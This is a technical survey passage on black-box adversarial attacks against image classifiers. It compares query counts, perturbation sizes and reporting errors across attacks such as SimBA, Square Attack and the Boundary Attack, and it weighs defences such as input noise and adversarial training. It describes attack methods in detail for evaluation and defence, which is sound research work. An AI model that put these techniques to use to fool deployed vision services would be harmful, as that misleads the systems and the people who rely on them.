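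These counts aren't directly comparable with SimBA's original median of 944, because they were measured under an L-infinity limit of 0.05. Changing every value in an ImageNet picture by that much gives an L2 size of about 19, almost five times the average size of SimBA's perturbations. A version of Square Attack for L2 limits allows a fairer comparison. It keeps the total size fixed and moves part of the perturbation from one square window to another. The results below compare the two attacks with an L2 limit of 5 and at most 10,000 queries. The medians cover only images on which SimBA-DCT, Square Attack and Bandits all succeeded.

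| Target network | SimBA-DCT, failure rate | Square Attack, failure rate | SimBA-DCT, median queries | Square Attack, median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 35.5% | 7.1% | 552 | 181 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.7% | 0.7% | 446 | 116 |
| VGG-16 | 7.9% | 0.8% | 332 | 80 |

The difference can be much larger on robust models. Against the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, with an L2 limit of 2, SimBA left 87.6% of the images correctly classified. PGD left 59.8% even with 100 restarts, and Square Attack left only 16.7%. High accuracy under SimBA may therefore mean only that SimBA failed to find adversarial images that exist.

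### Score-based attacks in 2026

Square Attack is still hard to beat. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, compared it with SimBA and their own attack, RIBA. For each image, RIBA trains a small network to predict how well a perturbation will work, and uses these predictions to improve its next proposal without extra queries. The attacks could change each value by 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet, with up to 10,000 queries per image. Each cell gives the success rate and the median number of queries for successful attacks:

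| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | ImageNet, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.8%, 116 | 84.8%, 1,021 | 80.4%, 690 |
| Square Attack | 100%, 67 | 99.6%, 31 | 99.9%, 102 |
| RIBA | 100%, 50 | 99.2%, 66 | 100%, 79 |

Square Attack needed more than three times as many queries on the transformer as on Inception-v3, probably because its stripes exploit a weakness of convolutional networks. On the hardest 5% of images for Inception-v3, RIBA needed a median of 1,484 queries, compared with 2,442 for Square Attack.

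Against undefended networks, the strongest attacks have little room left to improve at these limits. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Square Attack, with at most 1,000 queries, fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.5% of ImageNet pictures and needed 134 queries on average. Attacks still succeed less often when the perturbation must be smaller. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 1, Square Attack succeeded on 87.8% of images.

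Other attacks keep SimBA's rule but change what each step does to the image. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) draws thin, visible lines on the image and keeps those that most reduce the correct label's probability. Once the lines cover a set share of the image, the attack tries to replace them one at a time with better ones. At a nominal coverage of 1% and a limit of 5,000 queries, it fooled VGG-16 on every image, a vision transformer on 95.2% and ResNet-50 on 90.0%. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) applies the rules of SimBA and Square Attack to the compressed code from which a diffusion model generates an image.

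### Better directions from a substitute model

An attacker who has a substitute model as well as scores can replace SimBA's fixed basis with directions more likely to affect the target model's scores. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) uses the gradient of a random mixture of the substitute's class scores. This version, SimBA-ODS, needed on average between a third and a half as many queries as SimBA-DCT. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2020) calculates which pixel patterns most strongly affect the substitute's internal representation and tries those first. SimBA++, from *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020), alternates between transfer attacks and an improved form of SimBA.

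GFCS, the full version of the substitute-gradient attack by Lord and colleagues, switches to the random mixtures of SimBA-ODS when no substitute's loss gradient helps. The table gives median queries on ImageNet with ResNet-152 as the only substitute. The L2 limit was about 12 for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and 16 for Inception-v3, much larger than in the original SimBA tests.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
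|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-ODS, original settings | 117 | 91.5 | 275 |
| SimBA-ODS, step size 2 | 15 | 11 | 36 |
| SimBA++ | 30 | 5 | 59 |
| GFCS | 6 | 4 | 18 |

Lengthening the step alone reduced the median number of queries for SimBA-ODS by a factor of almost eight. Running a SimBA-type attack with a step much smaller than the perturbation limit allows can therefore make a model look harder to attack than it is.

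In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, the best score-based attack overall was MCG, which also combined queries with substitute models. Square Attack was the strongest of the random-search methods, which include SimBA.

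## How do the four tests compare in strength, and how should their results be measured?

The results so far come from different networks, image sets and perturbation limits, so you can't learn much about which test is strongest by comparing them. A linear classifier avoids this problem because you can work out the result of every test by hand.

### One classifier, four tests

Take a grayscale image of 32 by 32 pixels and a classifier with two labels. The classifier computes the score

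s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄ − b

and returns the correct label while the score is positive. Every weight has size 1/32, with varying signs, so the squared weights add up to 1. The score then equals the L2 distance to the decision boundary. Suppose this distance is 0.5. The calculation ignores pixel clipping, although in a real image the larger changes would push some values outside the range from 0 to 1.

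Gaussian noise changes the score by a normal random number with standard deviation σ. One noisy copy in a hundred gets the wrong label when the distance to the boundary, 0.5, is 2.33 standard deviations, which gives σ = 0.215. Noise of this strength has an L2 size of about 6.9, almost 14 times the distance to the boundary.

White-box FGSM shifts each of the 1,024 pixels by ε in the direction that lowers the score, for a total drop of 32ε. The label changes at ε = 0.016. The perturbation then has an L2 size of 0.5, so no shorter one would change the label.

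If the substitute's gradient has the right sign at 60% of the pixels, transfer FGSM lowers the score only a fifth as much as it would with every sign right. The attacker then needs ε = 0.078, with an L2 size of 2.5.

Pixel-based SimBA with a step of 0.2 lowers the score by 0.2/32 with each accepted step, so it needs about 80 steps. At 1.5 queries per step, that is about 120 queries. The perturbation's L2 norm is 0.2 × √80, or about 1.8.

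The Boundary Attack starts far away and approaches the nearest boundary point, so its distance converges to 0.5. Progress is slow near the end. From a distance of 0.55, a sideways step with z = 1 allows the attack to shrink the distance by only about one part in 10,000.

If 64 pixels instead have weights of size 1/8 each and the other 960 have zero weight, the squared weights still add up to 1, so the noise result and the L2 distance to the boundary don't change. But the absolute weights add up to 8 instead of 32, so both versions of FGSM need an ε four times as large.

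SimBA now needs only 20 steps, because each useful pixel lowers the score four times as much. But only one pixel in 16 is useful, so the attacker has to try about 315 pixels to find 20 useful ones. Each pixel that isn't useful takes two queries, and the whole attack takes about 620.

| Test | Weight on all 1,024 pixels | Weight on 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 1% errors | σ = 0.215, L2 6.9 | σ = 0.215, L2 6.9 |
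| White-box FGSM | ε = 0.016, L2 0.5 | ε = 0.063, L2 0.5 |
| Transfer FGSM, 60% agreement | ε = 0.078, L2 2.5 | ε = 0.31, L2 2.5 to 10 |
| SimBA, step 0.2 | 120 queries, L2 1.8 | 620 queries, L2 0.9 |
| Boundary Attack, converged | L2 0.5 | L2 0.5 |

The range for transfer FGSM in the last column depends on the substitute's gradient. If that gradient is zero wherever the target's is, the attack changes only 64 pixels. If it is non-zero everywhere, the attack also changes the 960 pixels that have no effect.

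Whether the second classifier is more robust depends on how the attacker is limited. It is four times as robust as the first under an L-infinity limit and equally robust under an L2 limit. It is weaker if the attacker may change only a few pixels by up to 0.2 each, because changing 20 pixels is enough to fool it, compared with 80 for the first. A defence that rearranged a network's weights in this way would raise the transfer FGSM curve and SimBA's query count without moving the boundary farther away in L2 distance.

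The ranking of the attacks also depends on what the tester measures. On the first classifier, the converged Boundary Attack finds the smallest perturbation, followed by SimBA, transfer FGSM and noise. If the tester counts queries to the target instead, transfer FGSM ranks first because it needs none during the search, and the Boundary Attack ranks last.

SimBA's place in the ranking depends on its step size, even for a single classifier. With step size ε, it crosses the first boundary after about 24/ε queries, with a perturbation of L2 size 4√ε. A step of 0.05 takes 480 queries and crosses at an L2 size of 0.9. A step of 1/64 uses every pixel once, takes about 1,540 queries and crosses at 0.5, the same L2 size as white-box FGSM.

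### Three ways to report a result

An attack's success rate depends on two limits, the perturbation size ε and the number of queries q. Let S(ε, q) be the share of initially correct images that the attack fools within both limits. If the classifier's accuracy on clean images is A₀, its accuracy under attack is

A(ε, q) = A₀ · (1 − S(ε, q))

The three usual measures each describe part of this function. A curve of accuracy against perturbation size varies ε at a fixed number of queries q, while a curve of success rate against queries varies q at a fixed ε. The median distance is the ε on the first curve at which the attack has fooled half the images. Noise and transfer attacks send no queries during the search, so only ε can vary.

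Dong and colleagues draw the size curve in two ways, depending on the attack. Attacks such as the Boundary Attack search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, so the tester runs them once per image and counts how many of the perturbations are smaller than each ε. Attacks such as FGSM take a fixed ε, so the researchers use a binary search to find the smallest ε that fools the model on each image.

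A query curve can distinguish two models that end up equally vulnerable. If an attack reduces one model's accuracy to zero after 10 steps and another's after 100, the second model is more resistant to that attack, even though an attacker who runs all 100 steps defeats both.

Different measures can rank the same two models differently. Dong and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and one adversarially trained with PGD. Each cell below gives the median L-infinity distance and the accuracy at a limit of 8 brightness levels, or 0.031. BIM is an iterative attack very similar to PGD. NES and NATTACK are score-based attacks that were allowed up to 20,000 queries.

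| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer FGSM | 0.067, 72.9% | 0.067, 71.3% |
| NES | 0.004, 0.0% | 0.048, 65.5% |
| NATTACK | 0.002, 0.0% | 0.030, 48.6% |
| White-box BIM | 0.002, 0.0% | 0.030, 48.3% |

Under transfer FGSM, which network looks more robust depends on the measure. The median distances are equal, and the ordinary network has slightly higher accuracy under attack. But its clean accuracy was also higher, at 92.6% against 87.3%. The formula above therefore gives attack success rates of 21% on the ordinary network and 18% on the adversarially trained one, which slightly favors the trained network.

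The other rows clearly show which network is more robust to small L-infinity changes. NATTACK found perturbations as small as white-box BIM did, so 20,000 queries with scores were about as effective here as full access to the network. Transfer FGSM showed almost none of the difference in robustness. Its substitute was itself adversarially trained, which may have made its perturbations poorly suited to the ordinary network.

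Two defenses' accuracy curves can also cross. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, kept higher accuracy than the PGD-trained network under white-box attack at a limit of 0.05 but lower accuracy at 0.15.

The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. Attack X is stronger than attack Y without qualification only if S(ε, q) is higher for X at every combination of perturbation size and number of queries. If X succeeds more often with 500 queries and Y with 50,000, which attack looks stronger on a single score depends on the query limit chosen.

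### Converting between units

Papers report L2 perturbations in at least four forms. Brendel and colleagues report the mean squared change, which is the L2 size squared and divided by n, the number of pixel values. Dong and colleagues use its square root, L2/√n, for ImageNet because their networks take images of different sizes. *ROBIC*, a benchmark of classifier robustness (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021), also divides by √n but measures pixels from 0 to 255, so changing every pixel value by one brightness level gives a value of 1.

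For a 224 by 224 colour image, √n is 388, so one such level corresponds to an L2 size of 1.52. The table converts several results for images of this size:

| Result | Mean squared change | L2 size | Brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, converged, Brendel and colleagues | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| SimBA on ResNet-50 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.98 | 2.6 |
| Boundary Attack in the SimBA paper's comparison | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.98 | 3.9 |
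| L2 limit for query curves, Dong and colleagues | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 12.3 | 8.1 |

L2 and L-infinity sizes have no exact conversion. The L2 size ranges from the L-infinity size, when only one value changes, to √n times that size, when all n values change by the same amount, as in FGSM.

The pixel scale can also differ without the results showing it. Many networks rescale input images to a range from −1 to 1 or from about −3 to 3. Maho and colleagues criticise papers that measure perturbations after this step, because the length of the same change then depends on the network. For example, every distance is twice as large on a scale from −1 to 1 as on a scale from 0 to 1.

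Some published distances disagree by far more than that. Brendel and colleagues' result for the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack on ResNet-50 corresponds to a median L2 size of 0.18. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) reports an average of 1.94 for the same attack on the same architecture. Query limits can't explain the gap, since this attack uses gradients. The use of means instead of medians, the attack settings and the pixel scale could all contribute. Comparing one paper's Boundary Attack results with another paper's SimBA results can therefore easily introduce an error larger than the difference between the attacks.

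### The Boundary Attack and SimBA in one table

Guo and colleagues compare SimBA and the Boundary Attack in a single table of untargeted results on ResNet-50. SimBA used 1,665 queries on average, and its perturbations had an average L2 norm of 3.98. The Boundary Attack averaged 123,407 queries and a norm of 5.98. At face value, the Boundary Attack needs 74 times as many queries as SimBA and produces perturbations 50% larger.

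Guo and colleagues didn't run the Boundary Attack for this table. They took its figures from Cheng and colleagues, who had reproduced it as a baseline for Opt-attack, their own label-only method. Cheng and colleagues also gave results for longer runs, which Guo and colleagues left out:

| Attack | What it uses | Average queries | Average L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 123,407 | 5.98 |
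| Boundary Attack, longer run | Labels | 260,797 | 3.77 |
| Opt-attack | Labels | 71,100 | 6.98 |
| Opt-attack, longer run | Labels | 127,086 | 4.71 |
| Opt-attack, longest run | Labels | 237,342 | 3.11 |
| SimBA | Scores | 1,665 | 3.98 |
| SimBA-DCT | Scores | 1,283 | 3.06 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Gradients | – | 1.94 |

The Boundary Attack's average perturbation of 5.98 depends on when the researchers stopped the attack. With about twice as many queries, its average perturbation was slightly smaller than SimBA's. But the longer run also widened the gap in query counts, using 157 times as many queries as SimBA.

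Opt-attack also performs better than the shorter table suggests. With nearly the same number of queries as the Boundary Attack's shorter run, it reached a perturbation size of 4.71, compared with 5.98 for the Boundary Attack. The shorter table gives its result at 71,100 queries, where the size was 6.98, which makes it seem to save queries by accepting a larger perturbation.

Guo and colleagues point out that the two attacks also receive different information, since SimBA uses the classifier's scores and the Boundary Attack uses only its labels. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, an attacker who lost access to the scores needed about 230 times as many queries. The extra information could therefore explain the entire 74-fold gap between SimBA and the Boundary Attack, so the gap isn't evidence that SimBA has a better search method. For someone who runs a service, the table is more useful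 as a rough estimate of how much harder an attack becomes when the service returns only labels.

Success rates aren't comparable either. The Boundary Attack starts from an image with a wrong label, so its success rate is 100% by construction, however large the perturbation. SimBA starts from the original image and can fail, as it did on 1.4% of images. But a SimBA success doesn't guarantee a small perturbation, because the step size of 0.2 and maximum of 10,000 steps only limited the L2 size to 20.

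In their test on Google Cloud Vision, Guo and colleagues made the comparison fairer by counting the low-frequency Boundary Attack as successful only if its perturbation was no larger than the largest one from a successful SimBA run. SimBA still succeeded far more often.

### Errors in running the attacks

When a perturbation is too large or a search fails, the cause may be the attacker's settings rather than the model. The most common problem is stopping the search too early. Doubling the number of queries can shrink the average perturbation by more than a third, as it did between the Boundary Attack's two runs. Attias and colleagues used a 50-step run, which is far shorter than either of these.

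Maho and colleagues looked for a point where more queries no longer help. They tested four label-only attacks on ImageNet and found that SurFree and RayS levelled off within 3,000 queries, while QEBA and GeoDA were still improving after 5,000. They chose SurFree for their benchmark because it reached much smaller L2 distances, and ran it with 5,000 queries. Three of the benchmark's four authors had also designed SurFree.

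A flat curve doesn't prove that the attack has found the nearest boundary point. For the 16 networks in the benchmark, the black-box distances were on average 20 times as large as those from a white-box attack. The two tests also ranked networks differently. Distances are in brightness levels:

| Network | White-box distance | Black-box distance |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.19 | 2.17 |
| ResNet-50, torchvision version | 0.10 | 2.77 |
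| ResNet-50, timm version | 0.15 | 4.35 |
| SEResNeXt-50 | 0.12 | 5.01 |

AlexNet looks more robust than SEResNeXt-50 to the white-box attack but less than half as robust to SurFree. Maho and colleagues explain such differences in two contradictory ways. When discussing their results, they take the white-box distance as a sign of how close the boundary is and the black-box distance as a sign of how complex it is, but in their conclusion they reverse the two. The first reading must be nearer the truth, because the white-box attack found wrongly labelled images at the shorter distance. SurFree's result also depends on how easily a search with labels can find such images.

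In a transfer attack, the attacker searches on the substitute, so they can't see when the target's label changes. Suya and colleagues ran several targeted transfer attacks on an ImageNet network. The attacks fooled the substitute almost every time after very few steps, but their success rate on the target kept rising long afterwards, in one case from under 20% to nearly 80%. Stopping as soon as the substitute gives the desired label would make the target look far more robust than it is.

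But more steps don't always help. When the target was adversarially trained, success peaked after about ten steps and then fell. Zheng and colleagues found a similar decline for transfer attacks with momentum, which worked best with the ten steps their inventors recommend, but adjusting the step size made 50 steps about as good or better. Other transfer attacks levelled off at around 50 steps.

Comparing attacks after an equal number of steps isn't necessarily fair either. In Suya and colleagues' tests, one attack did slightly worse than another after 100 steps but ran nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had 30 minutes for each batch of images. The researchers recommend running attacks until success levels off and comparing them at equal running time, since a real attacker has no reason to care about the number of steps.

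Untuned settings cause similar problems. In the linear example, changing SimBA's step size changed its result by a factor of more than three. Lord and colleagues reduced the queries of one SimBA variant almost eightfold by lengthening the step. Dong and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack with its authors' default settings and kept all attack settings the same for every defence. This makes the test consistent, but a defence could benefit if the defaults work poorly against it.

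Maho and colleagues go to the other extreme. Their "best effort mode" searches for the settings that give the smallest successful perturbation on each image. This measures the attack at its strongest but multiplies the computation needed, so they prefer attacks with few settings to tune.

The starting image also affects how many queries the Boundary Attack needs. In *Copy and Paste*, a 2019 study of targeted label-only attacks, the attacker starts from the original image with the most recognisable parts of a target-class picture pasted onto it. The study reports that its best run of the Boundary Attack against Inception-v3 needed a median of 1,028 queries, a reduction of 81%.

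Finally, a comparison may be unfair because one attack has resources that the other lacks. ODS-RGF, which uses four substitute models, needed 1,242 queries on average, while Square Attack, which had none, needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models, tried transferred perturbations first and ran Square Attack only on the images where these failed. This combination needed 117 queries and succeeded on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%.

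### Errors in counting the results

An attack's success rate can be misleading if it includes images the classifier already mislabels. If a classifier is 76% accurate, for example, an attack that changes nothing will "succeed" on 24% of the test images. Guo and colleagues removed misclassified images, and Dong and colleagues left them out of untargeted success rates.

Maho and colleagues remove the effect of clean accuracy with a measure called the half-distortion, the perturbation size at which accuracy falls to half its clean value. This is the median distance over the initially correct images. They found that accuracy usually falls exponentially with the size D:

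A(D) = A₀ · e^(−λD)

The half-distortion is then ln 2/λ. The torchvision ResNet-50, for example, has a clean accuracy of 77.9% and a black-box half-distortion of 2.77 levels. The formula predicts an accuracy of 39% at 2.77 levels and 19% at 5.54. It fits well enough, with an average R² of 99%, that one number can summarize most of the curve, but a good fit doesn't make the underlying attack stronger.

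An average query count hides failed attacks if it includes only the successful ones. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) averages queries this way, with a budget of 1,000 queries per image. In two of its tests on small images, Sign-OPT had nearly the same average, 682 and 679 queries, even though it fooled 7% of the images in one and 32% in the other. Counting each failure as 1,000 queries would raise the averages to about 980 and 900.

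An average can mislead even when every attack succeeds, because a few images can need far more queries than the rest. If 95 images take 500 queries each and five take 20,000, the average is 1,475 and the median is 500. The median describes a typical image better, but someone paying for all 100 attacks needs the average to calculate the bill. A wide gap between the two indicates that the query counts are skewed by some difficult images. SimBA's average on ImageNet was almost twice its median, while its targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 had an average of 322 and a median of 297.

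Zheng and colleagues report the average and median number of queries alongside the success rate. Their benchmark, BlackboxBench, allows 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. Some images resisted every attack or took a very large number of queries. Plots of the decision boundary suggest that these images lie unusually far from it, which helps explain why the query counts are skewed.

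Success rates and average query counts changed only slightly across five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each set containing one picture per class, and the attacks kept the same ranking. Results for individual images varied widely, so a test on 20 or 50 pictures is much less reliable.

A large perturbation limit can hide differences between attacks. When Zheng and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32 brightness levels, all but one of the score-based attacks they compared succeeded on every image. With a limit of one level, none succeeded on more than 31% of images.

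Rounding to whole brightness levels matters when perturbations are very small. A real image file can have a white-box distance of 0.10 levels only if about one value in a hundred changes by a full level. Maho and colleagues round the white-box result at the end but round after every step of the black-box attacks, because this gave better results.

A tester who runs several attacks should also avoid averaging their results. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 72.9% accuracy under transfer FGSM and 0% under NES or NATTACK. The average is 24%, but an attacker who can use NES reduces the network's accuracy to 0%. RobustBench, a benchmark for defences, instead counts an image as robust only if every attack on it fails. It tries a simple attack first, then uses stronger ones on the images the network still classifies correctly.

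### What an evaluation should state

A reader needs the following details to interpret a result or repeat the test:

- **Access:** whether the attacker sees labels, some scores or all scores, and which substitute models and training images are available.
- **Images:** how many the tester used, how they were chosen, and the model's accuracy on them before the attack.
- **Perturbation size:** the type of size, the limit, the pixel scale, the image dimensions, and whether the tester rounded and clipped the final image.
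- **Search:** the query limit, step size, starting image and number of restarts, with an explanation of how the tester chose them.
- **Results:** accuracy across a range of perturbation sizes, and success across a range of query counts for at least one fixed size.
- **Failures:** how many images the attack failed on, and whether the average and median queries include them.
- **Convergence:** how much the result changes when the attack runs for twice as long.

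Guo and colleagues report most of these details for SimBA, including the step size, the maximum number of steps and the number of images. They also plot success rate and average L2 size against queries. But they set no fixed size limit, so their success rate can't be compared directly with Square Attack's.

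## Which defences work by denying the attacker information, and which attacks do they leave open?

An attack can fail because every misclassified image is far from the original, or because the attacker can't find the ones nearby. Many defences aim for the second outcome. They leave the decision boundary roughly where it was and deny the attacker useful gradients, accurate scores, consistent labels, or the chance to send many similar queries. Such a defence improves results only on the tests that rely on what it removes.

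The table shows how strongly six such defences affect each test. Entries with a question mark are predictions based on how the defence works. The others are measurements or follow directly from the defence's design.

| Defence | Gaussian noise | Transfer FGSM | Boundary Attack | SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Little? | Little? | Little | Strongly? |
| One-step adversarial training | Unclear | Moderately | Unclear | Unclear |
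| Noise added to every query | Little? | Little? | Strongly | Strongly |
| Rounding or compressing images | Little | Somewhat? | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Distorted scores | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Strongly? |
| Detection of similar queries | Not at all | Not at all | Strongly | Strongly |

### Defensive distillation

A neural network turns its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function:

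pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

In defensive distillation, the defender trains a first network at a high temperature T and uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network at the same temperature. The defender then deploys the second network with T set back to its normal value of 1, and its logits are far too large for that temperature.

Suppose T was 100 during training, and the logit for "cat" exceeds the logit for "dog" by 500. At the training temperature, "cat" has a probability of 99.3%. At T = 1, the probability of "dog" is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which a computer normally rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so its sign is zero at every pixel and FGSM returns the original image.

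The temperature doesn't affect which logit is largest, so it has no effect on the label. FGSM failed on the distilled networks that Brendel and colleagues tested, but the Boundary Attack still found small perturbations:

| Dataset | Median squared change, ordinary | Median squared change, distilled | L2 size, ordinary | L2 size, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.68 | 1.81 |
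| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The CIFAR-10 figure more than doubled, but it is a squared distance, so the perturbations became only about 50% longer. They still changed a typical pixel value by less than one brightness level.

Distillation probably hinders SimBA too. If the service reports a probability of exactly 1 for "cat", a small step leaves it at 1, and the attacker discards every direction. Transfer FGSM avoids the problem because its gradient comes from the substitute model. A white-box attacker can divide the logits by T again.

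### One-step adversarial training

A network can also learn to mask its gradients without anyone intending it. Adversarial training with FGSM takes little compute because each batch needs only one extra gradient. But training can reduce the loss either by making the network robust or by curving the loss surface near each image so that the gradient no longer points towards damaging perturbations. In the second case, FGSM produces weak training examples that the network classifies easily.

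Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found this in an Inception v3 network adversarially trained on ImageNet. The training used a one-step variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the label with the lowest predicted probability, with changes of up to 16 brightness levels. This attack produced 19% as much loss as a multi-step attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% as much on the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network had larger gradients on average, so a flat loss surface can't explain the difference.

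Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its training perturbations from other networks whose parameters stay fixed, so the network being trained can't weaken those perturbations by changing its own loss surface. The table gives error rates on ImageNet. The last column shows the highest error rate across 20 transfer attacks, which were crafted on networks not used in training.

| Network and training | Clean images | White-box one-step attack | Worst transfer attack |
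|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

After one-step training, a network made more errors on perturbations from other networks than on perturbations from its own gradient, which is a sign of gradient masking. The training still gave some protection against transfer attacks, but much less than you would expect from the white-box results. Ensemble training closed most of the gap between the white-box and transfer results. FGSM was the strongest of the transfer attacks, so these results apply directly to the transfer FGSM test.

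A simple change to the white-box attack exposed the masking. Tramèr and colleagues first moved every pixel up or down by 8 levels at random, then computed the gradient and used it to move each pixel by the remaining 8 levels. This raised the error rate of the one-step-trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that followed the gradient for two steps reached only 58.3%, so a random direction was more useful than the gradient close to the original image. Networks with ensemble training were about as vulnerable to the random-start attack.

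The Inception-ResNet with ensemble training won the first round of a 2017 competition, where defences faced transfer attacks from other entrants. It averaged 95.3% accuracy on an easy selection of ImageNet pictures. The winner of the final round had the same average, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues didn't test query attacks, but they point out that an attacker with confidence scores could take a random step and then estimate the gradient there. Brendel and colleagues expect the distorted region around each image to spoil such estimates as well as the gradient itself. If so, SimBA's first steps could also mislead the attacker.

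### Noise on every query

The defender can also add a little Gaussian noise to every incoming image. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, used σ = 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels. The noise lowered clean accuracy only from 76.1% to 75.5% on ImageNet and from 91.3% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10.

SimBA compares the score after a step with an earlier score, and the two now contain different noise. For a flat boundary, we can calculate how often the comparison still gives the right answer. In units where the score equals the distance to the boundary, a step of length ε in a random direction typically changes the score by ε/√n. The noise changes the difference between the two readings by about √2 · σ. The probability of a correct comparison is

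1/2 + (1/π) · arctan( ε / (σ√(2n)) )

With SimBA's usual step of 0.2 on an ImageNet image, this is 61% at σ = 0.001 and 51%, barely above chance, at σ = 0.01. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, it is 58% at σ = 0.01.

SimBA has a further problem with noise because it records the score each time it keeps a change. Some of these scores are low only by luck, and later steps then have to beat a value that the image can't normally produce. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, Byun and colleagues measured an average L2 perturbation size of 0.57 with the defence, compared with 4.02 without it. At a step size of 0.2, 0.57 corresponds to about eight accepted steps.

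Noise disrupts the Boundary Attack because the attack works close to the decision boundary, where a little noise easily changes the label. Suppose a candidate image is 0.005 beyond a flat boundary, so the classifier mislabels it when there is no noise. At σ = 0.01, noise restores the correct label in 31% of queries, and the attacker then rejects a good step. An image 0.005 short of the boundary gets a wrong label equally often, and the attacker may continue from it although it isn't adversarial. During label-only attacks on CIFAR-10, noise at σ = 0.01 changed the label in about 25% of queries, compared with 2% on clean images.

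Brendel and colleagues suggested that label-only attacks could cope with randomness much better than score-based ones. The success rates below don't support this. The L2 limit was 1 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet.

| Attack | Dataset | Queries | No defence | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 84.6% | 61.3% | 20.0% |
| HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 89.2% | 81.9% | 22.7% |
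| HopSkipJump | ImageNet | 20,000 | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% |
| SimBA, pixels | ImageNet | 20,000 | 74.4% | 50.4% | 10.0% |
| SimBA-DCT | ImageNet | 20,000 | 95.2% | 68.4% | 10.4% |

Randomly resizing and padding each image similarly lowered the average success rate of six query attacks on ImageNet from 87.9% to 22.5%, even though Athalye and colleagues had already defeated this defence with a white-box attack.

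### Larger steps and repeated queries

An attacker can respond by taking larger steps, which change the score by more than the noise does. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, therefore studied the ratio α = ν/μ, where ν is the standard deviation of the defender's noise and μ is the size of the attacker's probing steps. For attacks that estimate a gradient from scores, their upper bound on the expected number of queries is proportional to

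(α + √2/2)²

Compared with no noise, the bound is about 6 times as high when the noise and the probe are the same size, and about 230 times as high when the noise is ten times larger. For search attacks such as SimBA, they show that noise reverses a comparison with probability at most

2Lν√n / |h|

where h is the true change in the loss and L limits how fast the loss can change. A larger step usually makes h larger, so this bound also depends on the ratio of noise to step size.

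Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) object in *Dashed Line Defense* that a defender needs lower bounds, whereas these are upper bounds. The objection is sound. Even if a SimBA step of 0.2 pointed exactly along the gradient of an ImageNet classifier, the second bound would be about 39 at ν = 0.01, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

The experiments give better support for the ratio. On CIFAR-10, NES, an attack that estimates gradients from scores, almost never failed when ν and the probe size μ were both 0.01, but it failed more often with smaller probes. Larger probes estimate the gradient less accurately. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

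The choice of attack matters even more. The table gives failure rates within 10,000 queries. Qin and colleagues tuned the attacks' step sizes and let them average up to ten outputs per image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, ν = 0.02 | ImageNet, no defence | ImageNet, ν = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 4.0% | 54.9% | 28.1% | 61.2% |
| NES | 1.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 24.5% |
| Square Attack | 2.0% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 10.1% |

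The noise is a strong defence against SimBA, but Square Attack, which changes whole blocks of pixels at once, still succeeded on about nine images in ten. Fine-tuning the network on noisy images let the defender raise the noise level ν to 0.05, but even then Square Attack failed on only 14.6% of ImageNet images.

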